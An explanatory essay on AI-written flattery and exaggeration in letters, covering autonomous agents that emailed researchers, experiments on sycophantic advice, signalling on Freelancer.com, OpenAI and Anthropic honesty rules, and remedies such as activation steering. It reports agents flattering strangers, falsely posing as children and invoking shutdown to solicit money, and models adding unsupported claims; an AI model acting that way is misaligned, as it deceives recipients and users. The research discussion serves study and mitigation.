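In 2026, agents from other projects began to write to strangers, and many of them asked for money. The ethicist Henry Shevlin, who studies whether AI systems have minds, received two such emails that show the change. The agent that wrote to him in February sought only a conversation. Fast Company reports in *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* that a Stanford student named Alexander Yue had given a Claude model memory, web access and limited credit, and told it to decide for itself what to do. It wrote to Shevlin that a recent paper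 of his addressed "questions I actually face". Shevlin found the email sophisticated and replied, but the agent could not read his reply.

The other came in September from an agent that Shevlin described as "about 12 days old" in a post that Blekhman (2026) reproduces in *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email*. The agent expressed interest in Shevlin's work on machine minds and wanted paid freelance work to cover the cost of its tokens. It went by Pip and stressed that it was not asking for charity, according to Life.ru's *«Токены заканчиваются»* (2026), which relays a report by the British site LADbible.

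Pip ran on iLands, a platform where people set up agents that do small jobs for pay. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, counted roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in about a week. He told Koebler (*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026) that nearly all began by mentioning his research on AI consciousness and welfare, and that most then asked for a donation or offered paid work. iLands founder Kaixin Tang apologised and said that neither the platform nor any person had directed the emails. If so, dozens of agents had separately settled on the same opening. One such email might persuade Sebo that the sender was particularly interested in him, but forty in a week would not.

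Other agents fitted their compliments just as closely to the recipient. Tom's Guide, in *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, quotes one that told the researcher Cameron Berg that his framework was among the few "doing careful empirical work" on AI consciousness. That may well be true. But the agent also claimed "first-person access" to the question, which nobody can confirm, so the overstatement was about the sender, not the reader. Some appeals for money were cruder. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes agents that asked for $20 and said they would otherwise be shut down, sometimes while pretending to be children. The threat of a shutdown may have some basis, since an agent stops when nobody pays for its tokens, but the claim to be a child is false.

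Many agents that wanted money did not flatter. The first one to contact the journalist Ernie Smith told him that a page on his website repeated a myth, then offered its services as a researcher. Smith writes in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he received more than a dozen offers within three days and found them insulting. An iLands agent called Christopher credited the developer Jonas Kgomo with a "solid instinct", then explained what was wrong with how he presented his product. Kgomo writes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that he found this harder to ignore than a generic pitch because it gave him something specific to disagree with.

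A need for money does not always lead to overstatement either. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from a Claude agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The agent listed the obstacles that had stopped it, linked to a record of its own errors and asked for nothing. Its operator had forbidden it to forge documents or to deny being an AI when sincerely asked, but the rules the agent listed did not mention exaggeration. Another agent, which wrote to the software entrepreneur Julien Danjou as Elif, had a new product to promote. Danjou reports in *An AI Agent Emailed Me* that he asked how many customers it had and was told zero.

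Like the agents that promoted the puzzle game, these agents had a goal to reach and little success to report. The two groups differed in their models, their instructions and the number of emails they had already sent, so the cases cannot show which difference kept these agents honest. Danjou also asked a direct question before he believed anything, which the games journalists had little chance to do.

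## How recipients react and what letters still tell them

Danjou could ask the agent that wrote to him how many customers it had, but a foundation director with a pile of applications usually has to judge a compliment from the letter alone. She is also a poor judge of it because it is about her.

### Why targets and onlookers disagree

Du and colleagues, who review some of the psychological research on flattery between people, say that flattery works because people want to think well of themselves. People readily accept praise that fits a favourable self-image, and they often like the flatterer more for it. Chan and Sengupta (2010) found that flattery from marketers can work even on people who discount it as insincere, because their initial favourable reaction persists alongside the sceptical one. According to Du and colleagues, praise from a computer similarly cheers people up and improves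 their opinion of the computer, even when they recognise the praise as insincere or inaccurate.

Onlookers get no such pleasure from the praise, so they have less reason to overlook the motive behind it. But the difference could also arise without vanity, if recipients and onlookers both reason correctly from different opinions of the recipient. Suppose that half of all applicants praise every funder, and the other half praise only funders whose work they admire. If the director believes that 90% of the honest applicants would admire her work, she expects compliments from 50 flatterers and 45 honest people in every 100 applicants. A compliment then leaves her 53% sure that the writer is a flatterer, hardly more than the 50% she started with. A colleague who thinks that only 30% of honest applicants would admire her work expects compliments from 50 flatterers and 15 honest people, so the same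 compliment leaves him 77% sure.

A letter to a foundation may well be read both by the person it flatters and by others. If the director passes it to her colleagues, the phrase "your visionary leadership" could please her but put them off.

### Users who receive approving advice

The best experiments on how people react to a sycophantic model concern users who ask it for advice. *Science* published one such study in March 2026. In the 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done. When readers of a Reddit forum had blamed the writer of a post, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also gave the models statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. Of the responses that clearly took a side, 47%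 endorsed the action.

They then tested how such approval affects people. In the first experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the forum had blamed them, and read a response that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table compares the sycophantic condition with the non-sycophantic one, and its first two rows give differences on a seven-point scale.

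| Effect of the sycophantic response | Imagined quarrel | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. Even so, a single conversation made them less inclined to apologise or make amends. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to the size of the effect.

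The experiments compared an approving response only with a more critical one, so they do not show how much of the gap came from the sycophantic model hardening people's views and how much from the other model softening them. A third group that received no advice would have helped separate the two effects. One likely reason for the gap is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to raise that person's point of view.

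These users trusted the sycophantic model more, whereas the onlookers in the study by Rehani and colleagues trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious. This fits the pattern for human flattery, although the two studies measured different behaviour. Participants in the imagined quarrels also preferred the approving response, even though they were not its real targets, so imagining oneself as the target may be enough to produce this preference.

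### When recipients know that a model wrote the message

Pike and Hickey were furious partly because they knew that their thank-you messages came from a machine. Most people who use a model to write a message don't say so. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested whether recipients suspect it anyway. In November 2024, 647 Americans imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you message, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four emails, but the researchers told participants different things about where the emails came from.

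Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a score on which zero is roughly the average across everyone in the study:

| What participants learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

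The penalty for known AI use was very large (d = 1.69), but people who learned nothing about the email's origin rated Alex as highly as those who believed that Alex had written it.

The scores also give a rough measure of suspicion. If people who are unsure simply average the two possibilities, and p is the probability they give to a chatbot having written the email, then

impression when unsure = p · (impression if AI) + (1 − p) · (impression if human)

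With the unrounded scores, p comes to 19.4%. For the cover letter it was only 14.3%, the lowest of the four.

Zhu and Molnar consider the 19% estimate too trusting, since 46% of participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that is the share of people who had done so at least once. On average, participants had sent such messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, including messages that AI had only edited. A 19% chance that a chatbot wrote a whole email may have been about right at the time. People's clearer mistake was to suspect nothing until the researchers raised the possibility.

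A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, had the same result for apologies by text message, dating profiles and a social media post. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious than anyone else. Participants thought senders who used AI had put in less mental effort and conveyed their true feelings less accurately, and these two judgements fully accounted for the penalty. All the scenarios were hypothetical, and participants, unlike funders, had no money at stake.

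### How suspicion spreads

Once people start thinking about AI, they may distrust even messages that give no sign of it. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on AI-written apologies, describes two experiments that Cao and Li published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. In the first, 546 people played an instructor receiving an apology from a student, and in the second, 561 people played a teacher receiving a thank-you letter. Each message carried a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous one or none.

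Participants found messages with signs of AI less sincere, especially when the signs were clear. The signs accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for apologies and 9% for thank-you letters, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of the next message even when it carried no sign of AI, and their suspicion made it seem less sincere. For thank-you letters, suspicion also made people less willing to return the kindness.

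This is compatible with Zhu and Molnar's results, because the video drew attention to a possibility people would otherwise have ignored. The participants were mostly Chinese students playing a role, so the effect may not be the same size for foundation directors. But a director who has recently read about AI-written applications could easily become more suspicious of an honest one.

Dunn (2026) reports in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* that people in University of Michigan research were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than negative ones. This may be because people have more to gain from faking warmth than hostility.

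People trust senders less when they disclose that they used AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found that people saw workplace messages written with AI as less trustworthy and authentic. Their participants said that disclosing AI use was important, yet gave lower ratings to messages that disclosed it. Lee also describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure reduced trust, but exposure by someone else reduced it most. If exposure reduces trust three times as much as disclosure, senders still lose less trust on average by concealing their AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that the chance is usually lower than that in everyday messages.

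The penalty also depends on what AI contributed. Glikson and Asscher, cited by Lee and by Zhu and Molnar, found that AI use hurt an apology less when it was limited to tasks such as translating or correcting grammar. Lee adds that disclosing AI use did not consistently reduce trust across ten studies of news articles, where readers mainly want information. A funding letter falls between a news article and a thank-you note, so AI authorship should damage its compliments more than its account of the walking programme.

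### What a tailored letter used to prove

A recipient who cannot tell which letters a model wrote can still work out how informative the average letter is. Economists call an action a *signal* when it reveals something that others can't observe directly, and a signal works best when it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Writing a tailored letter used to take an hour or so of thought, so keen applicants were more likely than casual ones to do it.

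*Bayes' rule* gives the value of such a signal:

P(keen | tailored) = P(tailored | keen) · P(keen) / P(tailored)

Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants are keen, and that 80% of keen applicants and 20% of casual ones send a tailored letter. Then 24 keen applicants and 14 casual ones send one, so a tailored letter raises the probability that its writer is keen from 30% to 24/38, or about 63%.

Now suppose that AI makes tailoring so easy that 95% of keen applicants and 85% of casual ones do it. On average, the recipient gets 28.5 tailored letters from keen applicants and 59.5 from casual ones. The probability that a tailored letter comes from a keen applicant is now 28.5/88, or 32%. Since 30% of all applicants are keen, the recipient learns almost nothing from the tailoring.

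The ratio between the two rates is what matters, and it has fallen from 4 to about 1.1, even though the letters may be better written than before and more keen people than ever send one. Generic letters, by contrast, are still informative, since only 12.5% of their writers are keen, compared with 10% before AI. But only 12 in every 100 letters are now generic, so throwing them out barely shortens the pile.

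Recipients who haven't noticed the change will keep treating tailored letters as 63% likely to come from keen people, and will be wrong about twice as many of them as they expect. Once they notice, they will ignore tailoring, even when an applicant spent an hour on it.

### Five million cover letters

This argument can be tested with data from the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. On 19 April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that wrote a cover letter for any job. Employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from the months before and after the button was introduced.

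They measured tailoring by comparing the words in each letter with those in the job description. Each word gets a weight,

weight = (frequency in the text) · log(N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of texts and n the number that contain the word. If a bakery wants a website, "bakery" therefore counts for more than "experience". The tailoring score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which is 0 when they share no words and 1 when they match perfectly. This is cheap to calculate but crude, because a letter that simply repeats the job description scores well, whether or not its claims are true.

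Using the tool raised the tailoring score by 1.31 standard deviations, a large effect. Workers who had previously sent generic letters improved most when they got access, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Before the launch, tailored letters were more likely to earn a *callback*, meaning that the employer opened a private chat with the applicant. This relationship weakened by 52% after the launch. The next table shows how much a one-unit increase in the tailoring score added to the probability of a callback, separately for letters written with the tool and for the rest.

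| Letters | Added probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0.0377 | – |
| After, written without the tool | 0.0242 | −36% |
| After, written with the tool | 0.0114 | −70% |

Employers may have recognised some of the tool's letters, which would explain the larger fall in the last row. But they also gave less credit to tailoring in the other letters, as would be expected if they could not tell which letters the tool had written. The researchers could not observe ChatGPT use, so some of those other letters may have come from it, and the 36% fall may not apply only to people who wrote their own.

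The relationship weakened by 51% among employers who had hired through the site before, compared with 29% among those who had not. Experience with earlier applicants may have helped the returning employers notice that polished letters had become common. By contrast, Zhu and Molnar's participants did not become suspicious from using AI themselves, perhaps because people learn more from reading dozens of similar letters for one job than from writing a few.

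The 52% fall is less dramatic than it seems because employers were already deciding mostly on other grounds. Before the tool, an increase of one standard deviation in tailoring went with a 17% higher chance of being hired, which matters to someone who applies for many jobs. But tailoring accounted for less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks, after allowing for other features of an application.

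Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same site with a different measure of how well a proposal fitted the job. They found that a good fit began to help applicants less soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so Cui and colleagues' figures, which start in January 2023, may miss part of the decline. They also found that applicants' effort, which employers could not see, no longer predicted fit after language models arrived. Among AI-written proposals the correlation was negative, so employers were right to give fit less weight.

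### What is still hard to fake

As tailoring lost value, employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, and the relationship between that score and callbacks became 22% stronger. This is sensible for employers but hard on newcomers, who have no reviews and could previously make up for that with a good letter. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, though their data cover only the first five months after the launch.

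Workers were also more likely to get the job when they spent longer editing the tool's draft. Each additional standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of success, about two-thirds of the average success rate for AI-assisted letters. The comparison is between applications by the same worker, so the result isn't just due to better workers editing more. But workers may edit more carefully when a job suits them, and that fit could explain both the editing and the offer.

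Bayes' rule suggests that the charity include facts that few weaker applicants could supply. Suppose that 60% of serious applicants can name a village doctor who will confirm their results, but only 5% of the others can. If 30% of applicants are serious, naming such a doctor raises the probability that an applicant is serious to 84%, whether a person or a language model wrote the letter. The opening line about the villages can still show that the programme is eligible, but it no longer shows that anyone at the charity read the foundation's website.

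Blekhman, a professor who recruits students and researchers largely through informal emails, has stopped reading those that seem AI-generated. He used to hire almost all his postdoctoral researchers through such emails. He now gets about 20 on a typical day, estimates that nearly all are written by AI, and says they are indistinguishable. He wonders whether applicants who claim to have read his latest paper have done so. He also suspects some applicants may not know they have applied, because an AI agent could have compiled a list of laboratories and emailed them all.

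His account is limited because he can count only the AI-written emails he recognises. He will presumably mistake a distinctive one for a person's work. His rule could also exclude keen applicants, who have as much reason as casual ones to want a polished email. He does accept using AI to improve what someone has already written, and objects only to using it to avoid thinking.

The laboratory's recruiting page now warns that clearly AI-generated emails are unlikely to get a reply. His solution may work better than the rule alone suggests, because keen applicants are more likely than casual ones to read the page and write their own email. A self-written email is then a signal of interest again, at least until AI agents learn to read the page and imitate a human voice.

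### When a model reads the letter

Many employers now use language models to screen applications, so the first reader of a letter may not be a person. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's choice of model matters. Eleven models each wrote cover letters for the same 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

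Evaluators who saw only the letter rated letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. By comparison, evaluators who saw only CVs rated well-matched candidates 2.25 points above moderately matched ones.

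Some models also favoured their own letters. Even when it also had the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference. In the worst combination of models, differences in who wrote the letters pushed about 1.8 of 25 well-matched candidates behind weaker ones. The effect is small for most applicants, but an employer who screens thousands of applications with one model would repeat the same bias every time.

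Pagan and colleagues traced the preferences mainly to style, such as readability and how closely a letter's content matched the job advertisement. Differences in positive language could not explain the preferences, because every model's letters scored about 0.996 on a sentiment scale with a maximum of 1. Most models also wrote more elaborately for moderately matched candidates than for well-matched ones. The models may have been compensating for weaker qualifications, but Pagan and colleagues did not check whether the letters overstated those qualifications.

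If the foundation used a model to screen its applications, flattery might affect the model differently than it affects the director. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges preferred flattering answers much more often than people did. But those answers praised the person asking the question, and a screening model might ignore praise of the director. The foundation could find out by having the model score the same applications with and without the compliments.

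## What developers ask of models and what reduces the behaviour

A foundation can discount flattery in a letter only after the letter arrives. Whether a model should write the flattery at all depends partly on how it should treat a reader who has never interacted with it.

### Whose speech the letter is

On one view, the charity worker is the only speaker. She signs the letter, her charity is responsible for it, and the director may not know that a model helped. A typist who copies out an employer's exaggeration has not lied. The worker may also have information the model lacks. If she once watched the director save a village clinic from closing, "visionary" may be her honest opinion, and refusing to write it would put the model's lack of information ahead of her knowledge. People also expect a funding application to argue its own case.

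The director, however, hasn't agreed to any of this and can't see the worker's instructions. If she believes the claim of "proven results", she may pass over an applicant who honestly reported a modest result. A model also writes for far more people than any typist. If it exaggerates for every charity that uses it, funders will find it harder to tell strong programmes from weak ones, and honest charities will have a reason to exaggerate too.

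If the worker knows the truth and asks for "proven results" anyway, she is deceiving the director and the model is helping her. If she asks only for a persuasive letter and the model adds the phrase, it is hardly her claim until she has read it and decided to stand by it. So even someone who thinks the letter belongs entirely to the worker should want the model to point out any claim that goes beyond the information she supplied. The remaining disagreement is about what the model should do when she understands the problem and still wants the phrase.

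### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, explicitly forbids lying to third parties as well as users. It is less clear about omissions, because it defines a lie of omission by its effect on the *user's* understanding. If a worker used a model to write to a director about a program with forty participants, and the letter reported only the ten best, it would mislead the director but not the worker, who would already know about the other thirty.

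The rule is also only a default, which a user can override explicitly but not by implication. A request for "a persuasive letter" therefore wouldn't permit an invented result, but "tell her the programme prevents falls" might. "Make our results sound as strong as possible" could be either an instruction about tone or permission to exaggerate. OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies, so the worker could break them by sending a misleading claim that the model was allowed to write.

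OpenAI wants models to argue for one side when a user asks, for example in favour of limiting city buildings to three storeys. It also lets them make up official statistics for a satirical article, because nobody would reasonably expect those to be true. That exception would not cover the letter, because a director expects the figures in an application to be true.

OpenAI's rule on sycophancy concerns the user, whom the model should help rather than flatter. Its nearest example to a flattering letter is a Valentine's card to the user's husband. OpenAI wants the model to ask about the tone and any special memories, and counts it as a violation to immediately write a card that calls the husband's love "a guiding light". The reason it gives is that a generic card would not help much, not that the sentiment might be false. Asking first would also suit the foundation letter, because a model that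 asked the worker what she knew about the director would have less need to make something up.

OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but does not mention the rules on lying or sycophancy.

### Anthropic's rules

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mostly by Amanda Askell with substantial contributions from Joe Carlsmith, holds Anthropic's models to a strict standard of honesty. It rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike. But the standard applies only to *sincere* assertions, in which the model claims in its own voice that something is true. Writing a persuasive essay on request is not a lie, because the user knows that the text need not express the model's views.

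The letter is an awkward case because the director doesn't share that understanding and reads it as a sincere report. Askell and Carlsmith treat helping a user deceive somebody as a question of avoiding harm rather than of the model's own honesty. They do not want the model to produce deceptive documents or help people who are trying to deceive others, but they leave it to weigh the harms and benefits, considering factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. An overdone compliment would probably do little harm, but a false claim about falls could divert money from a better programme and lead frail people to rely on an untested one.

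Developers hold a model to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests. They also don't want it to weaken a piece of work without telling the user, so a model that replaces "prevents falls" with "may improve balance" should mention the change.

Anthropic also wants a model that negotiates on somebody's behalf to be honest and considerate towards the other party, though not to represent that party's interests. This would apply fairly directly to an agent that corresponds with the director. It is less clear whether it applies to a letter that the worker signs and sends herself, since the director never joins the conversation with the model.

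The table applies both companies' rules to four versions of the case. Neither company discusses the letter, so the entries are inferences.

| Situation | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The worker asks for a persuasive letter, and the model adds "prevents falls" | Breaks the default against misleading third parties | The higher standard for unrequested behaviour applies |
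| The worker asks for "prevents falls", knowing that nobody measured falls | She can override the default, but may break the usage policies | The model weighs the harm, and may object or refuse |
| The worker asks for warm praise of a director she knows nothing about | Unclear, since praise is seldom plainly true or false | Not the model's own assertion, and probably little harm |
| An agent writes to the director in its own name | The default applies, and deception needs explicit authorisation | The model's own standard of honesty applies |

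The companies' models sometimes fall short of what these documents ask for. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 went against the company's own Model Spec. Anthropic's analysis, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Its classifier checked, among other things, whether praise was in proportion to the merit of a person's ideas.

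Those figures concern users, but rules that protect users can also protect recipients. If the worker wrongly believes her programme prevents falls, a model that corrects her will also keep the mistake from reaching the director. Such rules help less with compliments the model makes up unprompted.

### Turning claims into questions

A developer can tell a model not to flatter or exaggerate, but such instructions often have little effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, for instance, the models still misrepresented products even though El and Zou had told them to stay faithful to the source. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried changing what the user says to the model instead.

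UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* began with yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. The researchers turned each question into ten non-question inputs, varying how certain the user sounded, whether the wording was "I believe" or "the user believes", and whether the claim was positive or negative. Two LLM judges scored the answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

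Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to other inputs scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the other inputs, "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement. First-person wording also produced more than third-person wording. Part of the gap between questions and other inputs is expected, because a bare question contains no opinion to agree with. The scores also depended heavily on the choice of judge, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute scores.

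The researchers then tested two ways of turning a user's claim into a question. Either the model that would answer rephrased the claim first, or a separate model rephrased it and passed on the question. Both methods reduced sycophancy considerably more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and using a separate model worked best.

This would be easy to apply to the letter. "Our programme prevents falls" becomes "Do the results show that our programme prevents falls?", and a model with the charity's data should answer that they do not. The request for praise could become "What do we know about the director's work?", to which the answer would be almost nothing. But the experiment covered only single replies to users on matters without a clear correct answer, so both uses are extrapolations.

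Rephrasing a user's statement as a question can also remove useful evidence. If "I've worked with this director for ten years and she is visionary" becomes "Is the director visionary?", the user's ten years of experience with her are lost. UK AISI leaves open how the method affects empathy, helpfulness and users' satisfaction. A person who shares a painful belief may not want it treated as a factual question.

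### Changing the model's internal activity

Developers who can get inside a model can change its behaviour without rewording the input or retraining the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations for responses that praised the user, did the same for responses that did not, and took the difference:

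w = (average with praise) − (average without praise)

They then added a multiple of w to the activations, h, while the model was writing:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. If the list had only two numbers, the first related to praise and the second to agreement, and w were (2, 0), then setting α to −1 would change activations of (3, 4) to (1, 4). The model would praise less and agree as much as before.

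This works only if the directions for praise and agreement are nearly at right angles, which means a cosine similarity close to 0. In the experiments, their similarity stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The researchers also compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, in which the user is right. These two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25.

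The second comparison matters because a clumsy remedy could make a model disagree needlessly. Suppressing agreement in an early layer would probably reduce the model's agreement with true claims about as much as with false ones. In later layers, developers can target only agreement with false claims. Weakening genuine agreement in Qwen3 30B hardly changed sycophantic agreement.

However, the main experiment made the models more sycophantic. It used only questions that the model could already answer correctly, and without intervention the model almost never endorsed a user's mistake, so there was little sycophantic agreement to remove. The results are therefore better evidence that praise and agreement are separate than that this method can remove either.

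The researchers did not separate deserved praise from undeserved praise, so weakening the praise direction might remove a well-earned thank-you from a letter along with "visionary leadership". All the praise they studied was addressed to the user, as in "You are fantastic", and praise of a director in a letter might have a different direction. Researchers could check this by weakening the praise direction while a model writes letters.

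### Finding features that grow with flattery

Flattery in most letters is a matter of degree, which a comparison of praise with no praise misses. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used seven levels in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. A model wrote a neutral response, rewrote it three times to be increasingly sycophantic, then started again from the neutral version and rewrote it three times in the opposite direction.

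The researchers passed the activations for every response through a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 65,536 features, with about 91 active for a typical input. They kept only the features whose average activity never fell between successive levels, either from neutral to most sycophantic or from neutral to least sycophantic.

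An invented example shows what the intermediate levels add:

| Feature | Neutral | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Keep |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Discard |

Someone who compared only the neutral responses with the most sycophantic ones would keep both features, although feature B does not follow the degree of sycophancy. If a feature rises steadily with sycophancy, the association is less likely to be accidental, but this does not prove that the feature causes flattery.

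To reduce sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, Bohacek and colleagues either set the chosen features to zero or pushed them the opposite way. They tested this with questions from users whose self-descriptions suggested which answer they would like. They report that the steered model was less sycophantic than models with comparable interventions, including an instruction against sycophancy and steering based on simple two-way contrasts.

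The test used ELEPHANT's scores for validation, indirectness and framing, which can penalise good manners, so some of the improvement might just reflect a colder style. One feature that the method identified as sycophantic already had the automatic label "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages". Switching it off might reduce grovelling, but it could also affect the "Dear Dr" at the top of an ordinary letter.

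Both methods require access to a model's activations. A charity worker who uses a commercial chatbot can't apply either, though the company that runs it could.

### Keeping profiles out until they are needed

Limiting what the model knows about the reader is simpler. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching user profile had the most effect when it came directly before the question, which suggests why this might work. A product could therefore answer factual questions without the profile and add it only when deciding on examples, order or tone. It could also leave out stored facts unrelated to the request, even if that means retrieving none.

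This remedy is inferred from experiments that added profiles, rather than from a product that restricted them. It also has a drawback, because the model has no reason to put the villages first if it isn't told that the foundation funds rural work. For a letter, the sensible compromise is to establish the results before giving the model any information about the director, then give it the one line from the website that affects how to present them.

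Developers can also act during training, by applying the penalty on sycophantic responses that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived or by changing the human choices from which reward models learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting these choices by the validity and subject of the user's claim, then rebalancing them so that agreement is not rewarded most where the user needs correcting. Models should still agree with true claims, because a model that disputed the charity's true statement about its 40 villagers would be no more useful to the worker than one that invented a result.

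### A procedure for a single letter

The worker can control what goes into a model and what she sends, though she can't retrain it. The following procedure is a proposal based on this evidence, not an established method.

1. List the facts about the programme and the director, with the source of each. Turn anything doubtful into a question.
2. Have the model draft the letter using only that list, with the facts that matter most to the director first.
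3. Check every claim and compliment against the list, and look for omissions that would change the director's impression.
4. Have a person read the final text and approve it before anyone sends it.

When Isley's team had a model settle its answer before adjusting the tone, its judgement changed less than when it did both at once. The model's writing should also be checked in a new conversation, because in the experiments with courtroom prosecutors, models were worse at recognising invented evidence while they were arguing a case. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that a model draft a response, criticise it as an expert evaluator would, and revise it, though they offer this as advice and not as a tested technique.

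The list for the foundation letter begins with the pilot's results, the line from the foundation's website and the director's name. It also records that the charity did not measure falls.

Writing this down raises two questions the worker didn't think to answer. The model asks whether a similar group went without the programme, because the participants might have improved anyway. It also asks whether she knows any of the director's work. If she replies that there was no such group, and that she moved the walks closer to bus stops because of the director's report on rural buses, the model adds both facts to the list.

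The model then writes a draft, and the check produces these results:

| Phrase in the draft | What the list supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "All 40 participants live in villages" | The charity's records | Keep |
| "Their balance improved significantly" | A small improvement | Change to "slightly" |
| "Our programme prevents falls" | Nothing, since nobody measured falls | Delete, and say what the charity measured |
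| "Your visionary leadership" | One report on buses | Replace with thanks for the report |
| "We have long admired your work" | The worker has read one report | Delete |
| No mention of a comparison group | There was none | Add |

The letter might end up like this:

"Your foundation funds rural work, and all 40 people in our pilot live in villages. After three months of walks, their balance had improved slightly. We had no comparison group and did not measure falls, so we are asking you to fund a larger study that would include both. Your report on rural buses led us to move the walks closer to bus stops, and I am grateful for it."

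The thanks are specific and the worker's own. The letter may still lose to one that promises "proven results", particularly if the director checks neither. The procedure cannot remove that disadvantage of honesty, but it lets the worker see what she would be claiming in the stronger version.

No check will catch everything. Suppose, for illustration, a draft makes ten claims, each with a 10% chance of being unsupported. About 65% of such drafts would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the check catches 80% of these claims, the figure falls to 18%, and if the worker then catches half of the rest, it falls to about 10%. This assumes that mistakes are independent, but a model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so the worker should look up the most important claims herself.

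She also has to read what she approves. OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects that an agent should control. When an agent asks permission for a sensitive or irreversible step, OpenAI wants it to state what information it will send and to whom. But the company also warns that too many trivial requests can train people to approve everything automatically. If the charity writes to 30 foundations, the worker could check the shared paragraphs once, then read only the sentences that differ from letter to letter, where the compliments will be. When a foundation replies, she should add the reply itself to the list, not the agent's summary of it, so that a polite refusal does not become an endorsement in the next letter.
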